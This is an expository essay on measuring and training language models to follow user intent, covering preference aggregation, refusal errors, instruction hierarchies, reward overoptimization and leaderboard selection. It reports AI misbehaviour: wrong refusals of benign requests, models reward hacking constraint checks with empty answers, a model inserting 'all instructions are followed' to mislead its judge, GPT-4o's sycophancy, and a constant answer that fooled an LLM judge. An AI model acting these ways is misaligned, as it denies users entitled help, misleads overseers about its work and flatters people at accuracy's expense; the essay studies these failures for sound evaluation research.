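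Rankings of offline methods depend much more on the setup. DPO and KTO swapped ranks on safety when the base model changed, and SimPO rose from last to first as the models grew. A developer who has saved preference pairs can reasonably start with DPO and try variants only if there is time to test them properly. The comparison should always include SFT alone, because its share of the improvement can range from most, as with Qwen, to none, as with Gemma.

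These studies mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than leading assistants. Programs or LLM judges graded the trained models, whereas people graded InstructGPT. None of the studies establishes which method makes a large current model best at following users' intent. A developer can get more relevant evidence from a small trial that starts from the checkpoint it intends to improve and compares SFT, offline DPO and DPO with regularly refreshed answers, with at least three training runs each, on recent requests from the product's users.

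## What a single number leaves out

A developer who chooses a training method by its win rate still doesn't know which users the resulting model serves badly. Suppose 60% of a product's users want brief answers and 40% want full ones, and these users compare a model that always answers briefly with one that always answers in full. The brief model's win rate is 60%, but it loses every comparison judged by a user who wants full answers.

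Another model might guess which length each user wants and be right 60% of the time in both groups. Its overall rate would also be 60%, but neither group would always get the wrong length. Collecting more votes would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two models.

### What preference training does with disagreement

Training on these votes makes the imbalance worse. A reward model fitted to them scores the brief answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty for drifting from it, *β*, is 0.1, the ideal RLHF model is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or 58, times as likely to give the brief answer as the full one. It gives the brief answer about 98% of the time, although only 60% of users chose it.

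Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as which group a user belongs to. They proved that a reward model trained in the usual way on such data ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's chance of being preferred to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives and all the people who might be asked.

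The answer that wins most comparisons can differ from the one that would benefit people most on average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it gains an average of 3.2 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The comparisons record which answer people preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Ranking answers by how often they win comparisons,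 known as the Borda count, does give the right order if the disagreement is only random noise of the same kind for every answer.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count. Its example has three equally common types of user, who value summaries of different lengths as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
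|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, and nobody wants it much. But under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. The ranking can also depend on which alternatives people saw. In another of their examples, raising a third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

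In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far the average value users get from a model's answers can fall below the best possible in the worst case. In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and a number *k* controls how reliably users pick the answer they value more. With *k* = 10 and one comparison per user, there are populations for which no method achieves more than about a fifth of the best possible average value. For large *k*, the guarantee for RLHF is at most about half as good as the best one available, and it can be far worse when training must keep the model close to its starting point. The analysis without that restriction also applies to leaderboards that fit one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's votes. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

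### Measuring preferences by group and by person

To find out whether users disagree, evaluators need several people to judge the same answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeler each. In such data, two groups with opposite tastes look the same as one group of people who can't decide. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a preference dataset in which at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Two thirds of the dataset is in languages other than English.

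*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest study to compare preferences by group. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two unnamed models at once about a topic of their choice and then compared them. The study covered 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's 2025 model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

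Preferences also differ by language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided Arena's votes by prompt language. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups preferred opposite models 42–47% of the time. The paper proposes judging a choice of models by its win rate in the group it serves worst. Optimizing for all voters together selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while optimizing for the worst-served group selected a mixture of four models. A company that can offer several models could use such a mixture as a shortlist.

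Individual users' rankings seem to differ even more, but much of the difference may be noise. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Chatbot Arena users. With the Bradley-Terry model, a user's ranking had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. With Elo, which adjusts ratings after each vote, the correlation was 0.43. Both methods used the same votes, so most of the apparent disagreement in the first figure comes from the choice of method. The users averaged 59 prompts each and the data covered 20 models, so a typical user saw each model only about six times. Even people with identical tastes would get quite different rankings from so few votes. A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than other users' votes do.

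Personalizing the model is one response to real disagreement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral, and that someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models for simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three. But the first figure is worse than guessing, and the test used only about 15 simulated raters, so this is weak evidence about real users. Shirali and colleagues note that a single shared model may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

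### When the user's wish conflicts with truth or safety

Even if all users agreed, a model could follow their intent at the expense of the truth or of other people. If a user asks the model to invent a hospital stay as an excuse for late rent, a grader can count a convincing lie as a success or a failure, depending on the grading instructions.

InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explained that any other priority in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. InstructGPT's win rate doesn't show how often these priorities conflicted. In most cases, the model followed harmful instructions. When asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, and a test of instruction following alone would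 count this as an improvement.

Combining helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model hides the conflict between them without resolving it. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

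| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgements | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when people judging by different standards would disagree. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, and agreement about helpfulness was 66.2%.

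Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness show which one a method favours. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored both qualities, and Perspective API, an automatic detector of toxic language, gave a separate score where lower is better. The averages in the table are simple means of GPT-4o's two scores.

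| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 7.21 | 0.066 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 7.19 | 0.069 |
| Preference Vector | 6.09 | 8.04 | 7.07 | 0.047 |
| DPO, safety first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.06 | 0.046 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 5.68 | 0.051 |

Preference Vector, Liang and colleagues' own method, is the most helpful but ranks third by average score. The two measures of harm also gave opposite results for Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF. GPT-4o rated them the least harmful, while the detector scored their language as the most toxic. A politely worded answer can still be dangerous, so harmlessness may itself need more than one score.

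### Wrong answers and wrong refusals

Wrong answers and wrong refusals need separate rates. The wrong-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and the wrong-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that it refuses. Very different models can make the same total number of errors. For example, on a test with 100 requests of each kind, a model that answers every request and one that refuses every request both make 100 errors.

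| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong refusals | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Refuses nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Refuses at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The total also depends on the mix of harmful and acceptable requests. If only 10 of 100 requests are harmful, the model that refuses nothing scores 90%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines the two errors in an F1 score that counts refusing a harmful request as a true positive. With equal numbers of harmful and acceptable requests, a model that refuses everything would score 0.67, and one that refuses nothing would score 0. That might suit a safety team, but it would be a poor measure of how well a model serves users.

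*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates for 21 open-weight models. These are some of its results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming wording.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |

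Across all 21 models, the correlation between the wrong-refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative, but neither rate can replace the other. Qwen did well on both, so a model can avoid one error without making more of the other, though the study's title suggests otherwise. The wrong-refusal rates are also more trustworthy, because the two LLM judges agreed much better about wrong refusals than about harmful answers.

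An average wrong-refusal rate can hide unequal treatment. On another benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B, a related model, refused to respond to a user who simply wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Leading models also wrongly refuse requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several of them on biology research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.6%. Both refused every time outside the benign category, so the whole difference came from benign prompts, of which Opus refused 91.7% and Sonnet 41.7%. Opus's higher overall rate therefore doesn't show that it is the safer model. There were only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so these rates may not hold for biology in general.

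Two models can also differ in how readily they refuse without differing in how well they tell harmful requests from acceptable ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, *F* is the share of acceptable requests that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

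discriminability = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

criterion = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2.

A model with a lower criterion refuses more readily. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of acceptable ones has a discriminability of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of acceptable ones has almost the same discriminability, 2.58, but a criterion of −0.76. On a balanced test, the first gets 90% right and the second 84%, although the second is no worse at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones.

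Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The prompts changed how readily the models refused much more than how well they distinguished requests they should refuse from those they should answer. All 13 refused more readily when the system prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. A business can therefore change a model's refusal rates by rewording its system prompt, and should measure them with the prompt it will use. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three frontier models on only 28–30 requests each, so their evidence is mainly about open-weight models. They also note that many safety tests count a clarifying question as a refusal, which penalizes a model for asking one when it should.

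### When instructions come from several parties

A model in a finished product receives instructions from its developer, the business that deploys it and the user. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares two rankings of these parties published by developers. OpenAI's Model Spec has a chain of command that starts with root rules, which no other party can override, followed by system, developer and user instructions. Text from tools, such as a web page the model has opened, has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a related but explicitly non-strict ranking, which leaves more to the model's judgement and makes some conflicts harder to grade.

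*IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that following an instruction and deciding which instruction should prevail are separate skills. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a rule for grading both. The grader removes every instruction that conflicts with one from a higher-ranking party, then checks whether the answer follows the remaining instructions and does not act on the removed ones.

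Suppose Maya uses an assistant in her letting agency's app, and the agency's system prompt bans legal advice. She requests a message to her landlord in under 60 words and asks whether he can legally charge her a late fee. The ban overrides her legal question, but her other instructions still stand. A model that writes a good short message and declines the legal question should get full marks. A model that refuses the whole request should fail, and so should one that answers everything. A rubric based only on Maya's wishes would give the highest score to the answer that broke the agency's rule. However, its scores would also reflect that declining the legal question left Maya without information she wanted.

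*IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when system prompts and users conflicted, LLM judges tended to wrongly prefer answers that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On answer pairs built from one existing set of conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge needs to state in the rubric whose instructions take priority and check the judge on known conflicts.

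Some tests state the ranking of instructions explicitly. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns each instruction a number and tells the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. This gives every conflict a clear answer, but it tests only whether the model can apply a ranking it has been given. In a real product, the model also has to work out who gave each instruction.

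A model can score high for respecting the ranking without serving users well. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a business may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want. When the business and its users want different things, evaluators should report how often the model obeyed the business and how often users got what they wanted.

### The case for a single number

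A company usually has to release one version of a model, and a list of separate scores isn't enough to choose it. Somebody also has to decide how many wrong refusals are as bad as one wrong answer. If the company writes that decision into a formula before testing, other people can see and object to it. Otherwise, managers may decide informally after seeing which version they like.

Separate scores also make it easier to quote results selectively. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, Preference Vector was the most helpful method, Reward Soup the most harmless and safety-first DPO the least toxic, so the developers of all three could truthfully say that their method came first. A developer with dozens of scores can nearly always find one on which its model ranks first. Using a total score fixed in advance makes this harder.

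People may also find an overall judgement easier to make. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they asked for an overall winner. Many ordinary conversations probably gave people little evidence about safety. An overall vote also lets each user decide how much speed, tone and accuracy matter, which an evaluator's formula can't do. The overall result can also agree with the results on separate qualities, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall and on all four. For a new user whose tastes are unknown, the average over similar users is a reasonable first guess.

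Most of these arguments support calculating a total, but none is a reason to hide its parts. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, publishes the component scores next to the composite. A developer measuring intent could likewise publish the total alongside the win rate in the worst-served large group, the two refusal errors, and the results when the business and the user disagree. If a new version raises the total but worsens one of these, the developer should explain why the tradeoff is worth it.

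## What happens when models are trained or selected on the score

Developers who publish a score usually try to raise it. They can train a model on it, or test many versions and keep the one that scores highest. Both methods can make the score a less reliable measure of whether the model does what users want.

When an ordinary model writes a message that passes all four program checks for Maya's request, the message is usually good, because a model that gets the details right tends to get the rest right too. But "11 June. Thanks, Maya" also passes all four. An ordinary model would hardly ever write that, so the checks work well until training rewards any message that passes.

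Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways this can happen. The mildest comes from random error. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent random error, and the two have equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is then expected to be only 1 point above the mean in true quality, because high scores tend to include errors in the answer's favor. Expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly than the score itself.

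Quality falls only if the score is systematically wrong about unusual answers. A reward model trained on data in which longer answers were nearly always better may keep rewarding length long after the extra words stop helping. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding raises the score without adding information. A sufficiently capable model could also deliberately manipulate its grader, but Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for that.

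### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges, because paying people to measure true quality throughout training would have been too expensive. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

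Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

best-of-N: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

*α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 16 would give 90% of the possible improvement. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1).

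Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalizing drift had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-N for a similar improvement. Two methods with equal KL divergence may therefore have optimized the score to very different degrees, so comparing methods at equal KL is not necessarily fair.

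DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO and related methods. A simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall in quality is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. It is unclear how many human comparisons a developer needs to delay the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but found no clear law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

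These experiments probably leave out part of the problem. The gold model was trained on human choices, and people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't measure this gap between what people choose and what they want. Further training on human preferences could therefore make a model serve users worse while its score keeps rising, even if the score predicted those preferences perfectly.

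### Meeting the constraints with a worse answer

Program checks are more exact than a reward model, but models can also exploit them through reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They used IFBench, where programs check only whether an answer meets the constraints added to a request. To look for reward hacking, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the underlying request, and averaged the three ratings.

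Frontier models with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers. All the models did well on the request alone, but adding a constraint lowered the quality of their answers, and the models with the highest constraint scores lost the most. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote an explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00 for quality but passed the constraint check. Artificial Analysis, a popular site for comparing models, measures instruction following with IFBench's constraint scores alone, so it would count this answer as a success.

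Some loss of quality comes from the user's own constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* gives the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, which is bound to be a poor recipe. A model that ignores this constraint can write a better one, so some models would score low on constraints and high on quality even if no model exploited the checks. The constraint doesn't account for the poor quality of DeepSeek's answer, because a full explanation can easily include five numbers.

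Training experiments give better evidence. Yoon and colleagues first compared published versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. RLVR had also covered other tasks, so they ran their own training on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They used five configurations: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through DPO. The table gives the averages on IFBench.

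| Training | Prompts with every constraint met | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| RLVR on program checks | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| RLVR with a corrected reward | 34.64% | 4.59 |

In one prompt, a model had to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before RLVR on program checks, the model gave a short, sensible explanation that passed. Afterwards, its whole answer was "config", which also passed. Across the five configurations, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the answer failed before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points where it passed both times. The second drop is more informative because the model's earlier, better answers had already met the constraint.

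### What the reward left out

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the answer. Then

*p*(*y*|*x*, *c*) = *p*(*c*|*y*, *x*) *p*(*y*|*x*) / *p*(*c*|*x*).

The left side is the probability of an answer given both the request and the constraints, which training should raise for good answers. The denominator is the same for every answer, so answers differ only in whether they meet the constraints and how probable they would be given the request alone. A program check measures only the first factor. "Config" and a proper explanation both meet the constraint, so they earn the same reward. They differ in the second factor, because "config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants a function explained.

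The obvious correction is to add a bonus for answers to which the starting model assigns high probability given the request alone. Yoon and colleagues tried this on the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 reached with program checks alone. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or pieces of words) and became repetitive, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Probability had been a reasonable sign of relevance among ordinary answers, but it stopped being one once the model was rewarded for raising it.

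Their corrected reward, CALIF, therefore has both a lower and an upper limit. Before RLVR, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The researchers then calculate each answer's average log-probability per token given the request alone. The constrained answer usually gives the lower limit and the unconstrained one the upper limit. During training, each new answer earns a reward as follows.

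- Below the lower limit, the reward is the fraction of constraints met.
- Between the limits, it is the fraction of constraints met plus 0.1, as long as the answer meets at least one.
- Above the upper limit, it is zero.

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9, and three answers meet every constraint. "Config", at −5, earns a reward of 1; a proper explanation, at −1.2, earns 1.1; and a repetitive answer, at −0.5, earns 0. Under GRPO, only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, so even the 0.1 bonus favours the explanation once all the answers meet the constraints.

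Both limits were needed to maintain quality. On the smaller Qwen3 model, quality was 4.01 with both limits, but fell to 3.51 without the upper one and 2.16 without the lower one. A stronger penalty for drift worked less well than the limits. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to keep quality at its original level, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%, compared with 28.78% for CALIF.

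CALIF kept less than half of ordinary RLVR's average gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the lost gain presumably came from answers like "config", which no user would want. On three rubric benchmarks with broader requirements, including AdvancedIF, models trained with CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on program checks alone did so in only 14.

The quality ratings also have a weakness, because LLM judges produced all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol alone rated the trained models, and the study reports no check against human ratings. The judge's instructions asked about depth and sufficient detail, so it may have marked some answers down just for being short. Any such bias would also affect the direct comparisons, in which it preferred CALIF's answers to those from ordinary RLVR with an adjusted win rate of 78.1%. The size of the drop in quality is therefore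 uncertain, but its direction is much better supported, because examples like "config" are bad by any reasonable standard and other researchers found similar effects with different measures.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that training a Tülu 3 model with RLVR on constraints raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench, the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, when the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 after 390. Some answers contained little more than the required words, and later ones included empty headings and a single phrase repeated many times.

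Rubrics are harder to satisfy with an empty answer, but an LLM judge can give a good grade to an answer that merely claims to meet them. When He and colleagues first trained Llama 4 Maverick on rubric scores, it began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards.

### When the score is the user's approval

Scores based on what users like can fail in the same way, by rewarding sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan usually wants an honest one, but may enjoy praise more and rate it higher. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that paid raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, also sometimes preferred well-written sycophantic answers to truthful ones.

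OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

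The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

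OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. But the A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, so a model that had learned to win approval would look better on it. None of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

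A company that tests a score against its own users should therefore measure more than whether they like the answers. Counting how often people repeat or correct a request is better, but a flattered user may do neither. Asking a sample of users some weeks later whether the advice turned out well would come closer to measuring whether they got what they wanted. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests before release, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B test results looked good.

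Later measurements suggest that an average rate of sycophancy can hide a serious problem on particular topics. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. OpenAI gave no comparable rate for the withdrawn update, so these figures can't show how much the problem has shrunk since 2025.

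### Picking the best of many versions

Publishing only the highest rating among several versions of a model inflates its leaderboard rating, just as reporting only the best checkpoint inflates a test score. Suppose a developer enters two equally good versions, and each measured rating has a standard error of *s*. The higher rating will exceed the true one by *s*/√π on average, or about 0.56*s*. With 1,000 votes per version, *s* is about 11 points on Arena's scale, so publishing only the higher rating adds about 6 points on average. The inflation grows with the number of versions.

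| Equal versions tested | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's 2025 release. Developers could publish only the result for the version they preferred. The researchers, several of whom worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, also entered two identical copies of one model. These scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

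The study also simulated private testing, and its text gives two different results, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on the assumed differences between versions. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It added that any developer could test private versions, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped.

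Arena was right that the copies' scores were consistent with chance. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance variation, so the overlap between the scores' intervals doesn't resolve the objection. Arena's better argument is that the inflation shrinks as new votes come in. If a developer picks the best of 27 equal versions after 1,000 votes each, and the winner then collects 2,000 more, its average inflation falls from 22 points to about 7. Arena promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 versions at once.

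New votes don't remove real differences between versions. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 1059 and 1097 only about 3% of the time, so the higher-scoring version probably appealed more to Arena's voters. Arena regards helping developers find such versions as a benefit. That is reasonable if the votes reflect what users want, but a developer can also choose a version for its charm. LMArena acknowledged, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta's Llama 4 entry on the site was a version customized for human preference. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the publicly released version to the site and changed its own rules.

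Automatic comparisons have been even easier to exploit. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, while the best verified model at the time had 57.5%. They designed the answer to confuse the judge about which text to compare, because asking for a good grade had hardly worked. The judge was a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and the same answer may not work on newer ones.

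### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most useful precaution is to keep one measure out of training and selection, and it has to measure something different from the score being optimized. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, its IFBench score rose by 16 points while its answers shrank to a fraction of their length. IFBench should be a good test of whether models trained on IFTrain have learned a general skill, because its constraints are new to them, but like the training reward, it doesn't measure whether the answer is any good. The model's score on AdvancedIF, which uses rubrics, did fall, but only by 1.8 points, so it is also worth tracking simple measures such as answer length.

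As with checkpoints, choosing a version on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes the inflation. If the developer keeps using the second set to make decisions, that set gradually becomes part of the selection too, so its prompts need to be replaced regularly. The prompts should also stay private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a fine-tuning set from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and doesn't represent its own leaderboard. The result still shows that training on similar prompts can greatly raise a test score. A weak judge can be exploited even when the prompts are private, however, since Zheng, Pang and colleagues developed their constant answer without seeing the test prompts.

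Leaderboards can also limit selection directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing the result of every version tested, with no option to withdraw it, and capping each developer at perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every result would let readers correct for the number of attempts.

Adding a second, different kind of grader during training can keep empty answers from scoring well. Goldstein and colleagues included content requirements scored by a judge in their reward, and the same Qwen model showed no comparable tendency to exploit it. Its AdvancedIF score rose by 0.9 points. Their tasks also differed from IFTrain's in format and topic, so they trained on a version of their tasks with a format closer to IFTrain's, and again the answers did not become drastically shorter. The topics still differed, but this result makes the content requirements the most likely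 explanation.

Yoon and colleagues tried a similar remedy by giving a bonus to answers that an LLM judge rated above a threshold. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning, using a larger judge led to higher-rated answers than CALIF (5.32 against 4.95), but they met every constraint slightly less often (41.0% against 43.3%). The judge used the same instructions as the final quality rating, which may have raised that rating. CALIF takes less compute because it needs no extra model, but a judge is a reasonable alternative for developers who can run one.

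*IFDECORATOR* (2025) combines a check on whether the answer serves the request's intent with "trip wires" that detect attempts to exploit the program checks. He et al. fine-tuned their judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and other odd additions and one against incomplete answers. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and no measured rate. A model can also learn to exploit a grader that contributes to its reward, so developers still need a separate grader that the model never trains against.

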